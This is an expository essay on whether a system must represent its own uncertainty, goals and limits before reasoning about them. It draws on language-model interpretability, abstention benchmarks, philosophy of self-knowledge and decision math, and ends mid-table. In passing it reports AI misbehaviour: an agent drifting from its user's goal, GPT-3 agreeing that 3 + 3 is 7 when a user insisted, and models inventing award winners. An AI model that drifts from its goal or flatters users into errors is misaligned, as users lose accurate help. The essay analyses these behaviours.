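# Must a system represent its own uncertainty, goals and limits before it can reason about them?

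## What the claim says and what would test it

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she leaves an exam question blank because she cannot recall the answer, and a computer program may use it when it replies "I don't know". Psychologists have long studied metacognition in people and animals, and AI researchers now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often assume the prerequisite claim, which is that a system can reason about a property of itself only if it has an internal representation of that property.

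The properties at issue are uncertainty, goal drift, ethical constraints and capability limits. Uncertainty arises routinely, as when someone asks a model who won an obscure award and the name it gives may be a guess. In goal drift, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal its user gave it. An agent told to cut a company's computing bill without slowing its website might, a few hundred steps later, be slowing the website to cut the bill. A hospital's assistant program reasons about an ethical constraint when it works out that an innocent-looking request for a summary would expose a patient's records. For capability limits, *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) sketches a robot whose gripper meets high torque and slippage. The robot maps the readings to the concept "heavy", registers that its grasping routine is failing,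 and derives the sentence "I know that I cannot lift this object".

That robot satisfies the prerequisite claim because its designer made it write down its limit. Other papers also build the representation in from the start. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) assumes an agent that already knows its own capabilities and the constraints its environment imposes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Awareness*, define awareness as a system's capacity "to represent and reason about its own states, capabilities, and the surrounding environment". Under that definition, a system that reasoned about its limits without representing them would not count as aware, so the definition is not evidence for the claim. To test the claim, we need separate definitions of "represents" and "reasons about", and some idea of where in a language model to look.

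### From question to answer inside a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain the process in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute the output probabilities, one for each possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

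In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) distinguish activations, which last only as long as the computation, from weights, the lasting numbers that hold what the model learned in training. An award winner's name can be stored permanently in the weights, while a state of being unsure about it arises only when the model is asked about it.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer and read those steps back as further input. This makes it unclear what counts as "internal". An agent's goal is typically written in its instructions, and a doubt may be written in its notes ("not sure about this name"). Once the model has read this text, its activations carry the information too, but they may lose it when the text is removed. So it matters whether a self-description is in the activations or only in the text. The text also doesn't reliably reflect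 what happens in the activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite evidence that whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on steps that make no sense.

### What "represents" can mean

The award question comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions introduced by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions as it can and skips those it is not confident it can answer correctly.

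In the weakest sense, a model represents its uncertainty if some internal state carries information about it, meaning that the state varies with the uncertainty and an observer could read the uncertainty off the state. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure this with what they call sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), where s is the property and r is the internal response. The entropy, H(s), is an observer's initial uncertainty about s, and the mutual information, I(s;r), is how much seeing r reduces that uncertainty. A ratio of 1 means that the observer can determine s from r without error, and 0 means that r provides no information about s.

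High sensitivity can mislead, as a toy example from Pohl and colleagues shows. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. The award question has the same problem. Models tend not to know obscure things, so a state that tracks how obscure a question is, which is a fact about the world, can look like a state that tracks the model's own ignorance. The remedy is to hold the rival property n (here, obscurity) fixed and compute I(s;r|n)/H(s|n) instead. This tests whether the activations still differ between questions the model can answer and equally obscure ones it can't.

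Even then, the system may not use the information. A brain area can carry accurate information that is only spillover from its neighbours and that no later process uses. A used representation is a state that carries information about a property and, when altered, changes the system's behaviour accordingly. Observation alone cannot establish use, because the state and the behaviour may share a common cause, so the experimenter has to intervene. In the award case, that would mean finding the activations that differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, pushing them towards "answerable", and checking whether the model now gives a name where it had declined.

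The strongest sense is metarepresentation, in which one of the system's states is about another, such as "my answer was a guess". *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes first-order representations, which are about the world (who won the award), from higher-order ones, which are about the system's own representations, for instance how noisy or reliable they are. The paper proposes that brains form the higher-order estimate by combining a reading of the present noise with learned expectations of how much noise is usual, since a reading means little without something to compare it with.

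The line between these senses is hard to draw for uncertainty, because uncertainty can stay implicit. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that it is a property of an observer's belief, not of the world. If a model gives Sugeno a probability of 0.4 and two other names 0.3 each, the entropy is about 1.57 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Later computations could use the whole distribution and weigh the names correctly without any state that represents the number 1.57 or "I am unsure". Whether brains keep the full distribution or a summary is an open empirical question, according to Walker and colleagues. Psychologists make a related distinction between first-order confidence, which is read directly from the signal that produced the answer, and second-order confidence, which comes from a separate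 evaluation of that answer.

Some philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) attributes this condition to Harding and rejects it, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. Errors are useful evidence either way. If a model declines a question it could have answered, and its activations look like those for questions it can't answer, an experimenter can correct the activations and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

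### What "reasons about" can mean

In the modest sense, a system reasons about one of its own properties when it acts suitably given that property, for example by declining the award question. In the fuller sense, it draws explicit conclusions about itself, including hypothetical ones. It might conclude that it doesn't know who won in 2010, that it would probably do better on a more famous prize, and that it could find out with a search engine. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about reasoning in general. Millière and Buckner contrast demanding accounts, on which a reasoner must take its premises to support its conclusion, with minimal accounts, on which an animal's flexible use of a mental map counts as reasoning.

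A system can act suitably by following a very simple rule. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a stress test of 100 questions without supporting evidence, where the right response was always to decline. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, declined none of them at first. It declined all 100 with an added instruction, and 98 with a gate that enforced declining. A system that always declined would get full marks on this test, so the result is no evidence that the model represented its uncertainty about any particular question.

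A test that mixes questions a model can answer with ones it can't is harder to pass through a blanket habit such as always declining, but its scores still need careful interpretation. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best rate, at 4 percent, but a model that declined every question would score 0 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79 percent and on net score with 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to get right. Knowing a lot and declining at the right moments are different skills that need not improve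 together, and neither score shows what happens inside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that models with more thinking time declined more often, and suggested that they may use the time to recognise what they don't know, though they might also just have become more cautious.

If a model's replies vary with whether it has the answer, its activations must carry at least as much information about its ignorance as the replies do, because the replies are produced from the activations and information cannot grow along a causal chain. So if "represents" means only "carries information about", the prerequisite claim is close to a truism for suitable action that varies with the property. The real dispute is about used representations and metarepresentations.

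A model can state an explicit conclusion about itself without privileged access, meaning knowledge that draws on the system's internal states and that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs would lack. For example, it can write a true and relevant sentence such as "I may be wrong about obscure awards" because its training text contains many remarks about what chatbots get wrong.

### Tools for looking inside

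A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, so it tests only whether the activations carry that information. In the best-known demonstration, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

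To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change its activations. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, so that it recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain. In ablation, researchers remove or average out part of the activations to see what stops working. Millière and Buckner describe one such study, where erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

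A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be right. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, but measuring its confidence is difficult. Output probabilities apply to tokens, not facts, so a model may split its probability between "Michio", "Sugeno" and "The award went to" even when all three begin the same answer and its confidence in that answer is high. If researchers instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, the number varies because text generation is random.

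Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief, all of which come in degrees. Accuracy means that the state mostly tracks the truth where the model ought to know it. Coherence means that the state respects logic and rewording, so that belief in a sentence goes with disbelief in its negation. Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model uses the state as a belief when producing its output. These conditions are hard to meet. Probes for truth that had scored over 80 percent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. The conditions were written for beliefs about the world, but they apply well enough to a state of "I don't know this", which should work for both awards and chemistry and survive a rewording of the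 question. Herrmann and Levinstein do not hold that belief requires an inner representation, since decision theorists can derive beliefs from preferences alone. They look inside language models mainly because behaviour provides so little evidence.

### The two-by-two test

The prerequisite claim says that reasoning never occurs without representation. Any case that someone examines falls into one of four cells.

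| | The system reasons about the property | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It represents the property** | Fits the claim but does not prove it | Representation is not enough; the claim stands |
| **It does not represent the property** | Refutes the claim | Fits the claim but does not prove it |

One clear case in the lower left cell, where a system reasons about its uncertainty, goals or limits without representing them, would refute the claim. Cases in the upper left, where it does both, can't establish the claim however many there are, because the representation might accompany the reasoning without supporting it. Ablation is a better test of whether the reasoning depends on the representation. If a model can tell which questions it can answer, and loses that ability when researchers remove one particular state, then its reasoning depended on that state. But this shows dependence in only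 one system, and another might reason about its limits without such a state.

The lower row is harder to fill, because failing to find a representation does not show that it is absent. A probe may be applied to the wrong layer, or may test for a single direction when the model uses several. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study in which the truth of more complex sentences was easier to read from later layers. A convincing case of absence therefore also has to explain how the system manages without the representation. The rule "always decline" provides that explanation for the 100 questions. The next question is whether that behaviour counts as reasoning.

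The test is also easier to run for some properties than for others. For uncertainty, an experimenter can score thousands of answers and look for an internal state that correlates with the errors. The same can be done for capability limits, using attempted tasks. Goal drift is harder to test because it is a gap between what an agent does now and what its user asked for earlier, and a model might represent its present goal accurately without representing that gap. Ethical constraints are also harder, because the model could be representing a fact about the world ("these records are private") or a fact about itself ("I am not to disclose them"), and either could lead to the same refusal.

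## Philosophical arguments for and against the requirement

A person who concludes "I don't know who won the award" has a thought about their own knowledge, which is a metarepresentation. Explicit reasoning about oneself therefore always ends in a metarepresentation. Philosophers disagree about whether the person needs an existing inner record of what they know to reach that conclusion. They may be able to reach it from something else, such as a failed search for the name or their past mistakes. If they can, the most interesting form of the requirement, that the representation must exist before the reasoning begins, is false.

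### Sentences about oneself

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued from what a useful robot would have to do. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, took a program's consciousness of self to consist in its having certain facts about its own mental processes. The argument has two premises:

1. A program acts deliberately only on conclusions it has drawn, and it draws them from sentences in its memory.
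2. Ordinary tasks require conclusions about the program's own beliefs, goals and abilities.

Such a program therefore needs sentences about its beliefs, goals and abilities.

Good examples support the second premise. McCarthy (1995) said that a robot will often have to conclude that it can't settle a question from memory and must look elsewhere. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy 1995) uses the example of a telephone number. The robot can show that it knows the number by deriving it, but showing that it doesn't know the number is harder. Every sentence follows from contradictory beliefs, so a proof that some sentence p does not follow from the robot's beliefs T would also prove that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within T, if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. McCarthy instead proves that if T is consistent,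 then so is T together with "not p", in which case p doesn't follow from T. More crudely, an ordinary database searches, finds no entry and returns "not found" without using any sentence about what it believes.

Goals raise a similar issue. A program can work through a stack of subgoals without being able to form any sentence about them. For that, according to McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, the stack must be "observable and not merely obeyable". As an example of a limit, McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, considers a robot's battery. One robot may know that

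∀s (LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s))),

which means that in every situation s where its battery is low, it will be aware of the fact. Another robot, with a broken sensor, may know that this is not so. A cut-off switch is enough to respond to a low battery. To charge early because no warning may come, the robot needs information about its own sensor.

The first premise is weaker because it holds only for systems designed to satisfy it. McCarthy was describing "pure logical AI", in which all of a program's knowledge consists of logical sentences, and he conceded that this restriction is inefficient and serves mainly to keep the discussion short. Nobody builds language models that way. McCarthy also loosened the conclusion by allowing that information about a belief's origins may be stored as sentences or may merely be observable in a way that gives rise to sentences, so a robot could produce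 the self-description when it needs one. The 2004 notes express doubt that self-observation needs any special mechanism.

In the same year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a workshop on the subject. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* distinguishes explicit self-awareness, in which a system has a model of itself that its general reasoning can use, from self-monitoring, in which it checks and corrects its own processes and may do no general reasoning at all. The report notes that adaptive and robust behaviour does not necessarily require explicit self-awareness. In one study it describes, learning programs that normally recover slowly from a sudden change in rewards did significantly better with a minimal loop that noted surprises, assessed them and responded. But it also describes KRAKEN, a program that asked people questions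 to fill a knowledge base. Because early versions of KRAKEN did not represent its goals, the program could not work out whether a given question would serve them. KRAKEN supports McCarthy's conclusion for programs that reason from stored sentences, for which the first premise already holds.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a well-known counterexample about goals in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978). He recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program meant "get the queen out early", and the tendency emerged from its other rules. Jerry Fodor, whose theory of mental representation Dennett was criticizing, replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a machine's rules may stay implicit, but the particular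 thoughts it has while applying them need explicit states.

A simpler defence of the prerequisite claim is that the chess program tends to move its queen early but doesn't reason about this tendency, and can't evaluate whether early queen moves lose games. The case shows that a system can have a goal it doesn't represent, which is consistent with the claim. The case still matters for goal drift, because an agent could acquire a tendency that appears nowhere among its stored goals, and a check of those goals would not find it.

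### Descriptions that affect what they describe

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) proposed what he called the reflection hypothesis. It assumes that a program reasons about the world through an inner process that manipulates representations of the world. A program could then reason about itself in the same way, through an inner process that manipulates representations of its own operations and structures.

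This describes one possible way to build such a program. It establishes a requirement only if one adds the premise that knowing is necessarily representational. Smith saw no reason to accept that premise, and he doubted even the weaker claim that one can build a knower out of representations. He wrote that there is "no proof that a powerfully self-referential system need be constructed of ...".

The thesis is more useful on what a self-representation would need. A system made of representations doesn't automatically have access to them, and its description of itself must also be causally connected to what it describes, in both directions. In Smith's example, a capsized canoeist gains nothing from reflecting if they can't remember what happened just before, or if they work out that they should have leaned downstream and then paddle as before. A representation with both connections is one the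 system uses. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) adds that reasoning about oneself requires both a name for oneself and a theory that makes sense of the thing named.

Smith built 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, to meet these conditions. An interpreter runs a Lisp program step by step, keeping track of what each name stands for and what remains to be done. Programs in ordinary Lisp dialects have no proper access to this information. A 3-Lisp program can call a special procedure that receives it as data, inspects or changes it, and resumes the computation from the resulting state. Another procedure can do the same to the first, and so on without limit.

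Gilbert Ryle had already used an endless series of this kind as an objection. *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacks the idea that to act intelligently is first to consider how to act and then to do it:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires a prior act of considering how to do it.
2. People can consider things intelligently or stupidly, so intelligent considering would require a further prior act.
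3. Nobody performs an endless series of such acts.

So some intelligent acts require no prior consideration. The same argument applies to self-monitoring. If handling uncertainty well always required representing it, and using that representation well required a second representation of how reliable the first is, and so on, nobody could start.

The usual reply to Ryle's argument is that the series ends in steps a mechanism simply carries out. Smith defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below, and shows that a finite machine can still implement it. Ryle's argument therefore refutes the claim that every step of self-management requires a representation of that step. It does not refute the claim that a system must represent its uncertainty, goals and limits before it can reason about them, because that claim is about reasoning, and a system can use a representation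 without reasoning about it.

Ryle also pointed out that a comment on oneself can't cover itself, much as a diary can't record the writing of its own last entry. Smith reached the same result for programs. When a process reflects, it gets a description of its state a moment earlier, so an agent that reviews its goals is always reading a slightly old record of them.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

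In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argue from skills, roughly as follows. A neural network stores what it has learned about a task in the same connections that perform the task. This mixes the different parts of its knowledge, so the network can't use one part separately or carry it over to another task. People can do both, so Clark and Karmiloff-Smith conclude that people must re-represent what they already know in a more accessible form, a process that Karmiloff-Smith called representational redescription. Before that happens, the skill is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system", a line that Dennett quotes in *Learning and Labeling* (1993).

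*Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A child who already uses the phrase correctly may start to say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", and later stop. Karmiloff-Smith took the odd phrase as a sign that the child had begun to compare the two uses. Correction alone can't easily explain the new phrase, because the child was already using the old one correctly. But the evidence is still a change in behaviour, and the inner re-representation is inferred from it.

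McClelland built some of the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had in mind, and accepts that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He and Andrew Lampinen later worked on a system in which a pattern of activations specified the connections of a second network. By transforming that pattern, the system could turn a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it, even for games left out of its training on such changes. Another process could thus operate on the system's knowledge. But Lampinen designed the system to put its knowledge in this form, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children do so on their own.

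Carassa and Tirassa also objected that redescription concerns how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. If they are right, a system may need only a new way to put an existing state to other uses, not a second state that describes the first. Browne (2019), in *Putting knowledge to work*, agrees with Karmiloff-Smith that flexible thinking requires explicit knowledge, but leaves unclear how such knowledge is linked to verbal report.

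Dennett accepted the distinction but disagreed with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith about its source. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest with no idea of the evolutionary rationale for doing so. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that the ability to re-represent such implicit knowledge comes before language and makes it possible, whereas Dennett speculated that language helps create this ability. A child repeats "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding the words, and the familiar sounds become labels that the child can later think about. On this account, re-representation can begin outside the head, so an AI agent's written notes might play the same part as the child's repeated words.

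John Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) helps clarify when a separate representation becomes necessary. Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel and never hear about weather elsewhere. Their remark "It's raining" concerns Z-land and leads them to take umbrellas there, but nothing in their thought has to stand for Z-land. Many thoughts concern the thinker in the same way. Someone who sees a ball coming and ducks does not need to represent whose head is in danger. Likewise, a system whose confidence signal only concerns its own answers can use the signal without any state that means "mine".

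The argument reaches its limit when a Z-lander telephones a friend abroad, because "raining" then has to be linked to a place. Similarly, a system that compares its reliability with a colleague's, or estimates how it would do with less time, needs a way to mark whose reliability is in question and under what conditions. This agrees with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's view that the purpose of redescription is to make knowledge usable beyond the task in which it arose.

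Perry also supplied one of the best arguments for the other side. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, who turned out to be Perry himself. He had many true thoughts about the person making a mess, but he rearranged the sack in his cart only when he thought "I am making a mess". A language model that states "chatbots often invent award winners" and then invents one is in a similar position, because it has accurate information about a class of systems it belongs to, but that information doesn't affect its answer.

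### Looking at the world instead

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that people can know their own minds without looking inwards. He observed that someone who wants to know whether they believe a war is coming considers the same facts as someone who wants to know whether a war is coming. Philosophers call this transparency, because people answer a question about their minds by answering one about the world. If the procedure works, a thinker can reason about a belief without first representing that they have it.

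Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), turned the observation into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. To follow the rule, you have to recognise that p is true, which involves believing p, so the belief you form about yourself must be true. Even a person who mistakenly thinks it will rain, and applies the rule, ends up with a true belief about what they believe.

Matthew Boyle objected in *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011) that the inference from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" is mad, because rain is no evidence about anybody's mind. Byrne replies that a method this reliable can produce knowledge even though its premise is no evidence for its conclusion. Their dispute about knowledge hardly affects the claim that a system must represent its own states before it can reason about them. A language model that has worked out that New Orleans is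 in Louisiana could answer "Do you believe that New Orleans is in Louisiana?" the same way. It would need a representation of the city's location and an ability to reword the answer, but no state that recorded its belief in advance.

The rule is less helpful with doubt. A thinker who tries to answer "Do I know who won in 2010?" by considering the award comes up with a name or nothing. The name may be a guess, and if no name comes, the thinker has to register its absence before drawing a conclusion from it. Sometimes the thinker can judge the strength of the evidence by examining it directly, for instance when two websites disagree. But if the doubt comes from how slowly or faintly the name came to mind, the relevant fact is about the thinker. The thinker's process has to carry that information somehow, though not necessarily as the thought "I am unsure".

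Byrne extends the approach to desires and intentions. To find out whether you want to go for a walk, you consider whether a walk would be desirable, and to find out what you intend, you consider what you are going to do. These rules are less secure than the one for belief. A depressed person may see that a walk would be desirable and still not want one, so Byrne allows other evidence to override the rule for desire.

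### Inferring one's attitudes as an observer would

A more radical proposal is that people often learn about themselves the same way they learn about others, by interpreting behaviour. Daryl Bem developed this idea as a theory of attitudes in the 1960s, partly to explain an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959). They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the $1 group later rated the tasks' enjoyability at 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for the $20 group and −0.45 for students who had told no lie.

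Festinger and Carlsmith thought that lying for only $1 caused discomfort, which the students relieved by changing their minds. Bem proposed that the students reasoned like bystanders, who would presume that someone who praised a task for so little liked it. When he described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the ratings, they also gave the $1 students a more favourable attitude than the $20 students. So the pattern does not require privileged access, though this doesn't show that the students reasoned as the outsiders did. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Most shifted their attitudes towards the essay, but those who expected the pill to make them tense did not, apparently because they blamed it for their discomfort. Behaviour and circumstances alone would not predict this, so an internal signal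 seems to have played a part. Bem had already limited his theory to situations where internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

Peter Carruthers defends a more general version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). People have one faculty for attributing mental states, he argues, and they turn it on themselves. It receives sensory material, including inner speech and mental images, but has no direct access to beliefs, decisions or intentions. It has to infer them, usually so fast that the result feels immediate. Carruthers relies heavily on cases where people confidently report attitudes that they probably didn't have. In a study by Gary Wells and Richard Petty (1980), students who nodded while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test their headphones, agreed with it more than students who shook their heads. Carruthers reads this as people interpreting their own nods, but the nodding may have changed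 the attitude itself, in which case the students reported it correctly. (Carruthers also explains much of animals' apparent confidence without any thoughts about thoughts.)

If Carruthers is right about people, they would still form metarepresentations, such as "I believe the editorial", and would still need inner states that carry information about their speech and behaviour, but the process that reports an attitude would not need access to it in advance. The prerequisite claim would then hold for representation in general but not for privileged access. The theory describes how human minds happen to work, so it can't rule out a machine that reads its own states directly. McCarthy pointed out in the 2004 notes that a program can have access to every component of its own memory.

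### Commitment as adaptation under constraints

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a way to judge whether a system is committed to a norm without deciding what the system represents. A constraint is any fact about a system that impedes its performance, such as a memory limit, hunger, or misleading text in a language model's prompt. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy open to a system with those constraints would better serve a given goal in a given environment. The experimenter changes a constraint, and if the system stays resource-rational, switching strategies where necessary, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity for that goal.

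The argument is that being committed to a norm means having the capacity to do one's best by it as conditions become harder or easier, and that an experimenter can observe this capacity from outside. Commitments then come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when very hungry or to avoid social awkwardness, while another gives in only when starving on a desert island. One commitment is stronger than another if the constraints under which it fails are a proper subset of those under which the other fails. This ordering is only partial, because it cannot rank someone who gives in only to hunger against someone who gives in only to embarrassment.

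Fleig-Goldstein applies the idea to two older OpenAI models. GPT-3 would often say that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and agree when the user insisted on 7. GPT-4 kept to 6, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. But a model that rejected every correction would also keep to 6, just as a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a set of unanswerable ones. To rule this out, the test needs to include both correct and incorrect objections.

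As a method, the proposal replaces the search for representations. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that search is hopeless for the foreseeable future, partly because of the failures Herrmann and Levinstein found in truth probes. The paper is explicitly neutral on whether commitment requires internal states such as beliefs. If it does, the behaviour shows that the system has them, just as a recall test shows some capacity for memory without locating it in the brain.

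But the capacity does require representation in some sense. If the best strategy depends on a constraint, and the system reliably switches strategies when the constraint changes, then something in the system must carry information about the constraint or its effects. If that information also controls the switch, it is a used representation. A laptop that enters low-battery mode, one of Fleig-Goldstein's examples, has one. This argument does not extend to metarepresentation. Fleig-Goldstein grants a weak commitment to a smart toaster that finds a way to make toast when unplugged and orders bread when it runs out, and would even extend the point to a stream that finds a new way downhill, though neither needs to think about its own performance.

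Critics may object that a committed agent must own up to its failures, which adaptation alone does not guarantee. Fleig-Goldstein replies that a meta-reflective agent can see "an error as an error", judged by what it was asked to do and what it said it was aiming for. This seems to reintroduce metarepresentation, because the agent would need to represent its own earlier answer and compare it with a standard. The toaster does neither, so either the definition requires more than adaptation or the reply claims too much for adaptation.

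Fleig-Goldstein also has to distinguish a starving vegan who eats meat and thinks it wrong from one whose norm includes an exception for survival. The test is to strengthen both people's resolve, perhaps with a drug or a vegan documentary. The first might then refuse the meat, while the second would have no reason to. But a documentary might also persuade the second person to drop the exception. To know whether the treatment removed a constraint or changed the norm, the experimenter needs independent evidence of which norm each person held.

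### Which argument works for which property

For uncertainty, the requirement is plausible if it means that the system must use some representation of uncertainty, but weak if it means that the system must first have a metarepresentation. A system that declines at the right moments must use some signal that varies with its chance of being right, and Perry's argument shows that this signal need not be about the system as such. Transparency explains knowledge of plain beliefs better than knowledge of degrees of confidence, particularly when the confidence depends on how the answer arose. A thinker may explicitly conclude "I don't know" after a search that finds nothing, as McCarthy's robot could with the telephone number if it accepted less than a proof. The case for a standing record of one's own ignorance is stronger when the thinker has to plan around that ignorance, for instance when deciding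 whom to ask.

Pursuing a goal and noticing drift from it have different requirements. Dennett's chess program shows that a system can pursue a goal without representing it. Transparency may let an agent report its current goal by considering what it is going to do next. But to notice drift, the agent must compare its original goal with its present conduct, and neither transparency nor an accurate report of the current goal supplies the original one. McCarthy's demand for a journal of past events and an observable goal structure is most convincing here. The agent must use representations of both the original goal and its present conduct to compare them, though the goal could stay in a text file until the agent rereads it, and the agent could infer its conduct from its own record, as Bem's bystander would. It doesn't need a metarepresentation such as "I have drifted" until the comparison is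 complete.

Ethical constraints fit transparency fairly well when the question is what to do. An assistant can ask whether disclosing a patient's records would be wrong, look at the facts about the patient and the request, and refuse. To do this, it must use a representation of the moral situation, but it may not need to represent its own commitments. Fleig-Goldstein's test can show how firmly the refusal holds under pressure. Deciding whether a rule against disclosure gives way in an emergency is more demanding, because the assistant has to reason about the rule itself as something separate from its habit of refusing. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith called this knowledge "to the system". To recognise a past disclosure as its own violation, the assistant must also connect the act, the rule and itself.

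Transparency works worst for capability limits. A person can tell whether they believe it is raining by considering the weather, but whether a robot can lift a box depends on the robot as well as the box. The robot therefore needs information about itself, such as a known motor limit or a record of earlier lifts, and McCarthy's broken battery sensor shows how specific that information may have to be. Here the requirement holds for used representations whenever the system's judgement has to follow changes in its own abilities. The information need not be private, however. Someone who had watched the same lifts could predict the next one equally well, and a robot that consulted its own log would be reasoning about its limits much as Bem thought people reason about their attitudes.

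## What mathematical results require of a system that acts well

Philosophers argue about the prerequisite claim mostly from examples. Mathematicians and engineers have instead started from how well a system performs and derived what it must contain. Most of their results concern the system's environment, but the simplest concerns the system's own chance of being right and can be proved in a few lines.

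### When to decline

Suppose that a test gives +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a system's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This exceeds the score of 0 for declining only if p is more than 3/4. With a penalty of k instead of 3, the threshold becomes k/(k + 1).

An optimal system answers a question it would get right with probability 0.9 and declines one it would get right with probability 0.5. To do this, it must decide whether to answer each question before it responds. The state that results from this decision varies with its chance of being right, so the system must carry some information about that chance.

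The argument extends to systems that are far from optimal. Suppose the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, and answering earns 0.6 on average for the first kind and −1 for the second. A system that can't tell them apart loses an average of 0.2 per question if it answers everything, so its best option is to decline everything and score 0. Any system with a positive expected score must therefore tell the two kinds apart at least some of the time.

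With a single known penalty, the system needs only a state with two values, "answer" and "decline". It needs more if the examiner may announce any of nine probability thresholds for answering (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9) and does so only after the evidence is gone. These thresholds divide the probability scale into ten bands. For any two questions in different bands, the system should answer one and decline the other at some threshold, so its state must already differ between them. If questions from every band can come up, the state must distinguish all ten.

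If the system can still read the evidence, it can wait for the threshold and then work out its chance of being right. Language models are usually in this position, because the question stays in the prompt and their weights don't change. The derivation then doesn't require the system to record its doubt before anyone asks, only that the information appear somewhere in the computation that leads to the choice. Finding out where and in what form requires experiments on models that abstain.

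### A counter that does the work of uncertainty

A small example shows how little machinery this can take. The world is in one of two hidden states, A or B, which are equally likely at first. The system receives independent signals, each of which is right 80 percent of the time. An A-signal is four times as likely in state A as in state B (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of A by 4, and a B-signal divides them by 4. If d is the number of A-signals minus the number of B-signals, the odds of A are 4^d to 1, and its probability is

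1/(1 + 4^−d).

| d | Probability of A | Best choice if a wrong answer costs 3 (threshold 0.75) | Best choice if it costs 9 (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Decline | Decline |
| 1 | 0.80 | Answer A | Decline |
| 2 | 0.94 | Answer A | Answer A |

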